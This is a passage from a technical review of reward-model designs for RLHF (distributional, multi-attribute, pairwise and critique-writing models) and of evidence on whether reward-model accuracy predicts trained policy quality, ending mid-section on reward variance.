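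Single-score models can do well on this test. Malik and colleagues trained their own with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and their best Llama 3.1 models scored 76% at 8 billion parameters and 88% at 70 billion. Training data also mattered, as the best Qwen 2.5 7B models scored 62% and 56% when trained on two preference datasets separately, and 88% when trained on both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger general model, scored 67% as a judge. So a reward model can recognise a tie without a special output, at least when the answers are as short and plainly equivalent as colour names, though two long essays of equal merit are a harder case.

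Scores on the Ties test predicted the results of best-of-n sampling less well than scores on most other parts of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the downstream tests, none of which directly required the ability that Ties measures. The selection method probably contributes too. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring response regardless of the size of the gaps between scores, so half of what Ties measures could not have affected the results.

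### A distribution of scores

A reward model that gives each response a single score can show that two responses are close, but not that a score is doubtful or controversial. Several designs therefore output a distribution of possible scores for each response. A distribution may be wide because the model was trained on too few similar responses, or because people disagree about the response being scored. More labels would narrow the first kind of spread but not the second.

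Training several reward models on the same data gives an estimate of the first kind. *Secrets of RLHF* does this with ten models. In one of its pairs, which Liu, Ge and Zhu reprint, a user asks for help with a running routine and both responses reply with a question. The average gap between the two rewards is 0.003 and the standard deviation across the models is 0.22, so the models consistently give a small gap. The results would be just as consistent if half the labellers had strongly preferred one response and half the other, because every model would have learned the same average. To represent disagreement among labellers, each reward model has to output its own spread.

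The simplest way is to output a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, as a reward model called URM does. If the scores follow independent normal distributions, then

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means that differ by 1, A wins 92% of the time if both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64% of the time if both are 2. But a gap of 0.25 with standard deviations of 0.5 also gives 64%. Votes on one pair therefore can't distinguish a slight difference from a large, contested one. The reward model has to infer which it is from how the same kinds of response fare in other comparisons.

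Averaging can also produce the wrong order. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied comparisons that depend on hidden context, such as facts about the labeller that the dataset doesn't record. They showed that Bradley–Terry training on such data amounts to a Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others and can differ from ranking by average reward. Suppose two answers give the dose of a drug, but one omits a warning. For 60% of readers the warning is irrelevant, and the shorter answer's reward is 3 higher. For the other 40% its reward is 10 lower. A labeller drawn at random from these readers picks the shorter answer 57% of the time, so a single score trained this way ranks it first, although its average reward is 2.2 lower.

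A distribution could expose the problem by showing that the plain answer is very bad for some readers, but only if the data indicate how bad it is. The votes on this pair barely do, because a person with a gap of 3 makes the expected choice 95% of the time and a person with a gap of 10 almost always does. Ratings, or comparisons with answers of intermediate quality, would be more informative.

The shape of the distribution matters for disputed comparisons. In the earlier example of a nervous speaker, two groups had gaps of 3 in opposite directions. Across everyone, the gap has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2.9. A normal curve with these values peaks at 0.6, a preference that nobody holds. A model called QRM instead predicts quantiles, the values below which given shares of the distribution fall. Quantiles can show both groups if they are spaced closely enough. In *Diffusion Reward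 Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) object that predicted quantiles are unstable in the tails and can cross, so that, for example, the 40th percentile comes out above the 50th.

The alternative, DRM, does not assume a shape for the distribution of scores. A frozen language model turns the prompt and response into a vector. A small network then starts from a random number and uses the vector to remove noise from it over ten steps, which produces a score. Repeating this from 32 random starting points gives 32 scores, which together approximate the distribution. One version was trained on 569,000 responses with ratings on up to 19 qualities, and another on 273,000 preference pairs.

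Wang, He and colleagues compared the first version's distributions with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 43% of responses had ratings at least two points apart. DRM matched the spread of helpfulness ratings better than a single distribution fitted to the whole dataset did. For correctness, the single distribution was closer on two of the three measures. DRM's output had several peaks for 38% of responses whose ratings were within a point of each other, and for 56% of those whose ratings were further apart. At these rates, people would have disagreed by at least two points on only about 53% of the responses with several peaks, compared with 43% of all responses, so several peaks are a real but weak sign of disagreement.

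Even a predicted distribution that perfectly matched human ratings would not show whether annotators genuinely disagreed or some of them missed a subtle flaw. Correctness ratings differed by at least two points for 42% of responses, almost as often as helpfulness ratings did. People can reasonably want different kinds of help, but whether an answer is correct is seldom a matter of taste, so much of the spread in correctness ratings probably came from annotators missing errors.

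Predicting a distribution improves accuracy only modestly on ordinary tests. Averaged over six scores from five benchmarks, DRM reached 66.2%, QRM 64.1%, and the single-score model that DRM uses as its frozen reader 64.3%. Much of DRM's lead comes from one benchmark, RMB, without which DRM averages 63.9%, QRM 64.7% and the single-score model 63.1%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a single-score model with different training data, averaged 76.9% on all six scores, so improving the data may do far more for accuracy than changing the output.

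What a distribution adds is a choice of how to use it. Wang, He and colleagues had DRM abstain from the 30% of decisions where its samples overlapped most, and accuracy on RMB's helpfulness pairs rose from 81% to 88%. An ordinary reward model could also abstain when its gap was small, so this gain alone doesn't show that the distribution was necessary. They also ranked responses by

mean − 0.4 × standard deviation,

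which can reverse the order. A response with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0 scores 1.2, and falls behind one with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores 1.3. This improved best-of-n selection on every test, but by less than 0.4 percentage points. The penalty is also hard to interpret when the source of the spread is unknown. If the spread comes from too little data, the penalty is a sensible precaution. If it comes from disagreement, the penalty favours responses that nobody minds over responses that some people love.

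### Separate qualities with weights

Disagreement is easier to handle when the reward model can say what it is about. A multi-attribute reward model scores several named qualities and combines them:

r(x, y) = w₁(x) r₁(x, y) + … + w_K(x) r_K(x, y).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and the weights add up to one. ArmoRM, a 2024 model, scores responses on 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, and uses a small network to set the weights for each prompt.

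Suppose the warm reply to the nervous speaker scores 4 for warmth and 1 for brevity, and the blunt reply scores 1 for warmth and 4 for brevity. With weights of 0.6 for warmth and 0.4 for brevity, the warm reply wins by 2.8 to 2.2. If the weights are swapped, the blunt reply wins by the same margin. Two people with opposite preferences can therefore agree on all four scores and differ only in the weights. A developer can change whose preference the reward reflects by changing the weights, without collecting new comparisons, which isn't possible with a single score.

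This works if the disagreement is between the named qualities rather than within one of them, as much of it seems to be. Length and format were among the most common causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, and both are easy to score separately. Wang, He and colleagues found that disagreement also varies sharply between qualities. In MultiPref, annotators took opposite sides on helpfulness in 43% of cases, while they agreed completely on harmlessness in 87%. But helpfulness itself covers several things people want, and scoring harmlessness separately doesn't distinguish among them.

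In subtle comparisons, a separate correctness score can show an error that a single overall score would hide, provided that the reward model detects the error. Whether the error changes the ranking then depends on the weights. Suppose a polished wrong answer scores 1 for correctness, 4 for clarity and 4 for tone, and a plain correct one scores 4, 2 and 2. Equal weights put the wrong answer first, by 3.0 to 2.7. A weight of 0.6 on correctness and 0.2 on each of the others puts the correct answer first, by 3.2 to 2.2. DRM's 19-quality version weights all its qualities equally, so it doesn't make this kind of correction, although it has the separate scores needed to do so.

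ArmoRM, which scores named qualities separately, averaged 62.3% on the six scores above, two percentage points below the single-score model it was built on. It did better than that model on RewardBench 2 but worse on RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions about knowledge and reasoning. The argument for scoring qualities separately is that people can inspect and reweight them.

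### Pairwise functions and cycles

All the designs so far ultimately give each response a single score that doesn't depend on what it is compared with. Such scores can't represent some patterns of preference. Suppose most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. To match the first two preferences, a score r would need r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C). But then r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the third preference.

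Such a cycle can arise even when every user is consistent. For example, if three equal groups of users rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two-thirds of users prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best a Bradley–Terry model can do is give all three responses the same score and predict 50% for every pair.

A pairwise preference function takes both responses at once and returns a score s(A, B), where s(B, A) = −s(A, B). The probability that A wins is σ(s(A, B)). The scores around a loop need not add up to zero, so all three can be log 2 (about 0.69), which gives the correct win probability of two-thirds for each comparison. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds such a function, the General Preference Model, by representing each response as a vector. In two dimensions, s(A, B) can be the product of the two vectors' lengths and the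 sine of the angle from A to B. Three vectors of length 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart, reproduce the cycle. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case, so in principle the more general model can represent any preferences that Bradley–Terry can.

In that paper's experiments, the General Preference Model predicted cyclic preferences that Bradley–Terry models struggled to represent, with Gemma-2B-it as the base for both. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) starts from the same limitation and separates preferences into a part that a single score can express and a cyclic part. However, the need for a pairwise function can be smaller than it looks, because the forced ties described above already produce gaps that don't quite add up. With θ = 2, two true gaps of 1 shrink to 0.90 each, but their total of 2 shrinks to 1.83 rather than 1.79. A pairwise function would fit that discrepancy even if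 nobody's preferences were cyclic.

For one disputed pair, a pairwise function adds nothing to a single score, since both would predict only how often people pick the warm reply. It has an advantage only with three or more responses. Even then, a true cycle has no best response for the policy to learn. Averaging each response's probability of beating the others would give each one a single score again, and in the example all three would get 50%.

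### Critiques and reasons

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment of two responses before it names a winner. This is the most expressive design, since the assessment can identify, for example, the line where a proof divides by zero. The assessment is useful only if its reasons are sound, and training on verdicts alone doesn't ensure that, because a guess between two responses is right half the time. A mathematical problem, by contrast, has so many possible answers that a wrong method seldom produces the right one.

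Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, judging them against the human critiques in the preference dataset HelpSteer3. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. In one example, two messages try to comfort a friend who has lost a job. The human critic objects that the second message plays down the friend's pain with phrases like "don't stress too much". A reward model can reject that message for a trivial reason and still receive full credit for its verdict.

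*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of a human expert's reasons a judge recovers. The study used GPT-5 to split the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points, and another model to match each point to at most one of the judge's reasons. The share of human points recovered is the judge's rationale consistency. One user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the response that the human expert preferred. The expert had listed four points, including that the losing response never named the game and exceeded 100 characters. o3 recovered three of the four, while o3-mini recovered none and praised the winner's emoji and its heading, which claimed to respect the limit. The two models had similar accuracy across the whole benchmark, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost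 50% lower. The best of the 19 models in the study, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, recovered only about 40% of the human points.

Both teams then used human reasons as a training signal. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave the reward model nothing for a wrong verdict, 1 for a correct one, and a bonus if GPT-5 mini, a language model, found that its main arguments overlapped enough with those of the human critic. In a test on 49 hand-labelled critiques, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when it judged them directly and 86% of the time when it compared them with the human ones. The human critiques evidently contained information that GPT-5 mini could not supply itself. Since few datasets include human critiques, the team also trained a separate model to predict the bonus where these were missing, and kept updating it as the reward model's writing changed.

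Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the two signals, so that a correct verdict earns little without matching reasons:

reward = average precision of the reasons × (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0).

Average precision is higher when the model puts the important reasons first. If the human list has four points and the model's first and third reasons match two of them, the value is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the matches come third and fifth, it is (1/3 + 2/5)/4, or 0.18. When the team rewarded the reasons alone, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

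The results on difficult pairs are encouraging:

| Reward model | Training signal | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

These are changes of ranking, and they are largest on JudgeBench, where the better response usually has sounder reasoning. The single-score Skywork model from 2024 got 70% on RM-Bench. Even the generative models trained on verdicts alone did far better, so the ability to reason before judging explains more of the improvement than the human reasons do.

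Wang, Wang and colleagues found a smaller effect. Adding the critique signal raised their 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4% (they report 64.8%, but their seven results average 63.4%). A single-score Skywork model with 8 billion parameters did better than this critique-writing model, averaging 68.7% on the same benchmarks. With 32 billion parameters, their model scored 73.0%, compared with 71.8% for a single-score model with 70 billion.

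Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiment, it lowered rationale consistency from 25% to 21%, while the combined signal raised it to 37%. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under verdict-only training and fell almost to zero under the combined signal. Checking evidence takes effort and often doesn't change the verdict, so verdict-only training does little to preserve it. On creative writing, which was not in the training data, the combined signal raised consistency only from 24% to 25%.

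A verdict between two responses records which is better but not by how much, so these designs improve the ranking of responses but lose the size of the gaps between them. To train a policy, developers have to turn many verdicts back into scores. Wang, Wang and colleagues do this with a tournament that eliminates a response after two losses.

Reasons are still the only output here that could be used to distinguish the three kinds of hard comparison. If one annotator cites an error and the other doesn't mention it, the pair is probably subtle, and someone can check whether the error is real. If both describe the responses accurately but weigh them differently, the pair is disputed. If neither finds anything of consequence, it is close. Neither team used reasons this way, and their training signals could make it harder. Both signals are based on the human list, so a reward model that finds a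 real flaw the annotator missed isn't rewarded for it and may be penalized. This mainly affects subtle comparisons, where annotators miss the most.

Disputed comparisons raise another problem, because two people can give opposite verdicts for equally good reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues built a second benchmark from 350 pieces of creative writing with three annotators each, and kept only the 207 cases on which all three agreed. A reward model trained on one annotator's list in the 143 discarded cases would learn to treat the other annotators' reasons as mistakes.

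## Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

Most of the evidence for the richer reward models in the previous section was that they ranked more pairs correctly. Developers care about this because they expect a more accurate reward model to train a better policy. Testing that expectation takes a lot of resources, because researchers have to optimise a separate policy against each of several reward models and then judge all the policies by a common standard. The studies that have done so report correlations between accuracy and policy quality ranging from below zero to 0.87, and one concludes that moderately accurate reward models work best.

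### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy. They used PPO to train T5, an older family of small language models, to answer ambiguous factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They trained each kind of reward model for different numbers of steps, which varied its accuracy from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then judged the resulting policies with another reward model of each kind. The finding held on all three tasks and for three sizes of T5.

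The judges were hardly more accurate than the reward models they were checking. Their accuracy was 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness, each within about a point of the best reward model in the comparison. The judges' scores could therefore fail to reflect a real improvement in a policy, or rise when the policy got worse.

Luck could also produce this pattern. The published settings list a single random seed, and the team looked for the best-performing run. If ten reward models were equally useful, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in ten. The best policy would usually come from a reward model of intermediate accuracy, so that result means little without repeated runs.

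A reward model trained for longer may differ in more than accuracy. It may also overfit more, and the size of its scores may change. The settings give one mean and one standard deviation for normalising completeness scores. If the team used these for every reward model, any change in the size of those scores would also have changed the size of the rewards.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models lead to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give rewards better suited to the task. But their measurements differed across tasks. The best-performing reward model gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, and less variable rewards for factuality. The policy trained on it stayed closer to its starting point for relevance, and moved further away for factuality and completeness.

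This evidence comes from one dataset and one reward-model architecture, and Chen and colleagues list both as limitations. It supports the modest claim that the most accurate reward model need not give the best policy, which Razin and colleagues also reach in a different way. It doesn't show that developers should prefer a less accurate reward model.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided the weak judge by using gold reward models. They made ten versions of a training set of about 105,000 comparisons, randomly flipping a different share of the labels in each, and trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each version. They used each of the ten in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 combinations. They optimised policies against each reward model by best-of-n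 sampling with n = 1,280 and by PPO without a KL penalty.

They scored each policy with what they call the normalised drop ratio:

ratio = (gold score of the policy optimised against the proxy − gold score of the starting policy) / (gold score of the policy optimised against the gold model − gold score of the starting policy).

Suppose the starting policy's responses average 1.0 on the gold model. Optimising against the gold model raises this average to 3.0, while optimising against the proxy raises it to 2.5. The ratio is then 1.5/2, or 0.75, so optimising against the proxy produced three-quarters of the gain from optimising against the gold model. A ratio of zero means the policy did not improve, and a negative ratio means it got worse.

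Wen and colleagues use this ratio as their measure of regret, although regret usually means how far a policy falls short, which here would be 1 minus the ratio. The positive correlation they report between accuracy and regret therefore means that more accurate reward models tended to give better policies.

They measured accuracy on the prompts and responses of RewardBench. The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and the ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.47 for PPO. Ignoring ties, this means that accuracy ranked two reward models in the same order as the ratio about 83% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

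Picking the most accurate reward model would have worked fairly well, but not reliably. Wen and colleagues ranked the resulting policy among the nine candidates and averaged one divided by that rank, which gave 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. Always getting the second-best policy would give 0.5, and picking one at random would give 0.31 on average.

Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality. To see how much accuracy ought to reveal, Wen and colleagues worked out the simplest case, in which the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise and both follow normal distributions. Each point of score that a policy gains is then worth a fixed fraction d of a point of true reward. They plotted the relation between d and accuracy numerically, though it also has an exact form:

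d = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5)).

An accuracy of 65% gives d = 0.21, 75% gives 0.50 and 90% gives 0.90. In this simple case, accuracy alone determines the outcome, and optimising the policy harder never lowers the true reward.

The experiments did not follow the formula. When the gold reward model was trained on unflipped labels, gold scores hardly dropped as best-of-n sampling grew stronger. When it was trained with 15% of labels flipped, they dropped noticeably for nearly every proxy, although some of these proxy-gold combinations had about the same accuracy as some in the first group. Independent noise can't cause such a drop, so the proxies must have overrated particular kinds of response. Accuracy is an average over test pairs, so it doesn't show how far a policy can exploit those errors.

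Random flips are also an easy test of whether accuracy predicts policy quality, because they create little of the shared bias that labellers or a flawed dataset can introduce. They don't favour long or confident responses, for example. With public reward models, accuracy has to predict the combined effect of differences in training data, size and biases.

### More responses per prompt, and calibration

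Wen and colleagues also tested whether several other measures would predict the policy better than ordinary accuracy on two responses. For these, they sampled five responses to each prompt. The table gives each measure's Spearman correlation with the ratio.

| Measure of the reward model | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
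| Spearman correlation within each prompt | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| ξ correlation within each prompt | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The ξ correlation, a newer statistic for comparing rankings, did best, but its gain over ordinary accuracy was only 0.04 to 0.05, and the figure for two responses varied by about that much between sampled test sets. More responses help a little, since five responses form ten pairs. Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt were generally better than more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

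Labelling costs reduce the advantage further. In a simulation with noisy labellers and a fixed number of comparisons, extra responses helped for best-of-n, but with quickly diminishing returns when that number was small. They made no significant difference for PPO. This evidence gives little reason to prefer long rankings for a benchmark where people are paid for every comparison.

Expected calibration error did not predict policy quality. It groups pairs of responses by the gap between their scores and compares the share ranked correctly with the share that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Doubling every score would spoil this match, but best-of-n would still select the same responses, and PPO without a KL penalty would still have the same optimal policy.

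So calibration had little chance to affect the results of these experiments. With a KL penalty, an overconfident reward model would push the policy further from the reference policy than the developer intended, just as a smaller β would. Wen and colleagues varied the penalty in an appendix, but they checked only accuracy there.

### Policies judged by people

A gold reward model can share its proxies' mistakes, especially when all of them come from the same base model. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the policies instead. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with each of nine public reward models that did well on RewardBench. For each of 8,000 prompts, the policy generated 16 responses. The response the reward model scored highest became the preferred response, and one at a randomly chosen rank became the rejected response.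 They trained on these pairs with DPO, then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between responses from two unnamed models. They collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, and the untrained model scored 1178. On the Elo scale that Chatbot Arena uses, the best policy would beat the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models gave no improvement, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest. Each rating was uncertain by about ten points either way, so the order within the top three and within the bottom four is very uncertain.

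Frick and colleagues then checked which measurements would have predicted the ratings. Accuracy on about 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena predicted them best, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on questions with a verifiable answer was less predictive, perhaps because users also vote on qualities other than correctness. Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

How well a reward model ranked 20 language models overall barely predicted how good the policy trained with it would be. Frick and colleagues think such a ranking is too coarse. A reward model can get it right by detecting the general style of strong models, but during training it has to distinguish between responses from a single model.

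A reward model's accuracy on one of its weaker categories of prompt, such as coding or mathematics, may also be more informative than its average accuracy. When the team used one of the lower category scores instead of the average, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. This is plausible, but nine reward models are too few to distinguish 0.80 from 0.77.

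The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 among nine items runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the estimate is very imprecise. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics across many kinds of prompt, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to overstate the true one. The experiment favoured the accuracy test, because the test's votes, most of the training prompts and the final judgements all came from Chatbot Arena.

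Because Frick and colleagues used DPO, their result is narrower than it looks. The reward model only picked responses from a fixed set of 16, so the sizes of its scores were not used in training. It also didn't have to score anything the policy learned to write later. This makes the experiment closer to a test of reward models for best-of-n than for PPO, and Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different things of a reward model.

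### Best-of-4 tests and personal preferences

RewardBench 2 makes the test more like best-of-n sampling. Except in its Ties section, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct one highest. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, compared with 50% on pairwise comparisons. If a reward model's mistakes on the three incorrect responses were independent, a model with 90% pairwise accuracy would score 73%, and one with 80% would score 51%. Real mistakes overlap, so real scores fall less, but the format still spreads good reward models further apart.

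Malik and colleagues compared the scores of 113 reward models with their results in best-of-16 sampling on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual questions and instruction following. The correlation was 0.87. Scores on the factuality section predicted the results best, and scores on the mathematics section were especially useful for predicting results in mathematics and coding.

RewardBench 2 used a fairly weak policy to write the 16 responses because stronger ones got so many answers right that there was little left to select. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, a reward model that picks at random succeeds 94% of the time, and a perfect one can add only 6 points. The benchmark is therefore likely to be a poorer guide than 0.87 suggests when a developer's policy is already strong on a task. In the same paper's PPO runs, benchmark scores were much less closely related to policy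 performance, partly because performance also depended on how well each reward model matched the policy.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on pairs where the correct answer depends on who is asking, so the pairs resemble disputed comparisons. In each of its 2,830 pairs, one response meets criteria drawn from a user's own account of what they wanted, and the other avoids them. Human raters gave even the rejected responses between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for meeting the user's criteria. The best reward model chose the correct response in at most 76% of pairs. In the main tests, the reward models received no information about the user, so they could succeed only where the user's wishes matched what people generally like.

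Ma and colleagues optimised a policy with half a billion parameters against six public reward models. A larger language model then judged the responses by each user's criteria. The reward models' accuracy on the benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 results and 0.37 with the PPO results. Accuracy on two older personalised datasets had weaker correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

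Six reward models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' claim that this correlation is strong. With six items, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Ma and colleagues respond to the concern about sample size by noting that they measured each accuracy on around a thousand pairs per domain. That makes each reward model's accuracy fairly certain, but the correlation is still calculated from only six models.

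The individual results are odd enough to justify caution. InternLM2-7B, the most accurate of the six reward models, gave the best policy under both methods, but InternLM2-1.8B, the least accurate and below chance in one domain, gave the second-best under both. PPO with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.36 in one domain and 0.02 in another, while the untrained policy scored about 0.14 in each. These runs had no KL penalty, and some of the policies evidently broke down.

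### Why best-of-n should be easier to predict

In the smallest case, accuracy and best-of-n performance are almost the same thing. Suppose a policy writes two responses to a prompt, one right and one wrong, and the reward model picks between them. With accuracy a on such pairs, it picks the right one a share a of the time. Random choice gets 50% and perfect choice gets 100%, so the reward model delivers

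(a − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2a − 1

of the possible gain. This is the normalised drop ratio for best-of-2. An accuracy of 75% gives exactly half the gain, provided that the test pairs resemble the responses the policy actually writes.

The connection weakens as n grows, because best-of-n uses only the top-scoring response, while overall accuracy gives the same weight to mistakes lower in the ranking. It weakens further in policy training, because PPO is affected by the gaps between scores and their spread as well as their order. In best-of-n, the reward model also keeps scoring the same kind of response, and even best-of-1,280 has a KL divergence of only about 6.2 from the starting policy. PPO without a KL penalty has no such limit and can produce responses unlike any in the test set. PPO results also vary with settings and random seeds, which weakens any measure's correlation with policy quality,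 however good the measure.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. On the original RewardBench pairs, Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. When they measured accuracy on responses sampled from the policy they were optimising, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.65. In an appendix, they repeated the PPO comparison with the same reward models and the same zero KL penalty, and got 0.48 instead of 0.61. If a repeat can move the result by 0.13, a difference of 0.14 between the two methods is not firmly established. In the same appendix, a moderate KL penalty of 0.05 raised the PPO correlation to 0.67. This fits the idea that a policy is easier to predict when it stays closer to its starting point, but the result is uncertain for the same reason.

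### The correlation depends on which reward models are compared

A correlation measures how much of the variation in policy quality goes along with variation in accuracy. If the reward models in a study range from terrible to excellent, accuracy will look like a good predictor even if it can't separate the good ones. Some of the studies publish enough detail to recalculate the correlation with one or a few reward models left out:

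| Comparison | All reward models | Left out | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16, 17 reward models | 0.92 | Three with deliberately flipped labels | 0.66 |
| Frick and colleagues, accuracy on verifiable answers, 9 reward models | 0.60 | Athene-RM-70B | 0.33 |
| Ma and colleagues, best-of-16, 6 reward models | 0.26 | InternLM2-1.8B | 0.70 |
| Ma and colleagues, PPO, 6 reward models | 0.37 | InternLM2-1.8B | 0.90 |

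The first two rows use Pearson correlations and the last two use Spearman's. The first row covers the 17 reward models, out of 113, for which Malik and colleagues published individual results. One of the three deliberately bad models scored 6% on RewardBench 2, far below chance, and its best-of-16 result was 21 when most others were around 50. No developer would have considered using it, but points like that make the overall correlation look stronger. In the last two rows, leaving out the outlier raises the correlation from negligible to high, but with so few reward models, neither correlation is very reliable.

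A narrower range of accuracy lowers the correlation between accuracy and policy quality, even when the underlying relationship is unchanged. Suppose the correlation is 0.87 in one set of reward models. If accuracy varied half as much in a second set, with the same underlying relationship and the same scatter around it, the correlation would be 0.66. With a quarter of the variation, it would be 0.40. A given difference in accuracy would be just as informative about policy quality, but the reward models would differ less in accuracy.

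Wen and colleagues found something similar when they varied reward models in other ways. In one set, they trained models of between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on the same data. In another, they trained the same model on increasing amounts of the data. The correlation was much lower in the second set, and they suggest this is because those reward models were so similar in accuracy.

*R-Align* (2026) reports an extreme case. Its generative reward models all picked the right response between 73% and 76% of the time on HelpSteer3, the dataset with written human critiques, and their accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the results of the policies trained on them. A score that counted a verdict as correct only if the reasons for it were also sound had a correlation of 0.95. This fits the earlier finding that judges with similar accuracy can differ widely in their reasons. It also suggests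 that once accuracy has levelled off, another measure is needed to choose between reward models.

Selecting reward models for high scores on a useful benchmark can make those scores correlate negatively with policy quality. Frick and colleagues chose their nine reward models partly because they did well on RewardBench, which left little useful variation in the scores. Some of the models may also have scored well by fitting the benchmark's peculiarities. A negative correlation within this group therefore doesn't show that reward models with lower RewardBench scores generally produce better policies.

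Developers usually choose among reward models that are all reasonably good, so the lower correlations describe their situation better than 0.87 does. They can safely choose a model with 75% accuracy over one with 55%. Accuracy is very little help in choosing between models at 74% and 76%, and on a test set of 500 pairs that difference is within sampling error anyway.

Developers can test reward models on prompts like the ones they will train on. In Wen and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results in mathematics, while accuracy on any other category had a correlation of at most 0.34 with those results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) likewise found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results of policy-gradient training much less well than accuracy on the training prompts. Once developers have narrowed the choice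 to a few reward models, they can use each one to select the best of n responses from their own policy and have people or a trusted checker judge the selections. This takes far less compute than a PPO run for each reward model, but it can't show how a reward model will score responses that the policy has yet to learn.

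## Why can a perfectly accurate reward model teach slowly?

Razin and colleagues found that policy-gradient training can be slow when a reward model's scores are in the right order but too close together. It can be so slow that a less accurate reward model produces a better policy in the time available.

### Reward variance

For one prompt, let r̄ be the average score of the responses that the policy writes. The reward variance is

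Var = E[(r(y) − r̄)²],

where the average E runs over responses y sampled from the policy. It also equals half the mean squared gap between two independently sampled responses:

Var = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²].

If two scores differ from the average by d and d′, the squared gap between them is d² + d′² − 2dd′. The first two terms each average to the variance, and the last averages to zero because the samples are independent, so the average squared gap is twice the variance.

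Reward variance therefore measures how well the reward model separates the responses that the policy is likely to write. A large gap adds little if it involves a response that the policy hardly ever writes. Suppose that a policy has four possible responses, in order of true quality, and two reward models score them:

| Response | Probability | Spread-out scores | Bunched scores |
|---|---|---|---|
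| A | 50% | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| B | 30% | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| C | 19.9% | −0.3 | 0 |
| D | 0.1% | −0.9 | −1 |
| **Reward variance** | | **0.22** | **0.001** |

Both reward models are 100% accurate. In the second, the gap between D and the other responses takes up almost the whole reward range, and 94% of the small reward variance comes from D, which the policy writes once in a thousand attempts.

### Why low variance flattens the objective

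The simplest policy to analyse is a tabular one, which has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each response and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function. Leaving out the KL penalty, the slope of the expected score with respect to a response's logit is

probability of y × (r(y) − r̄).

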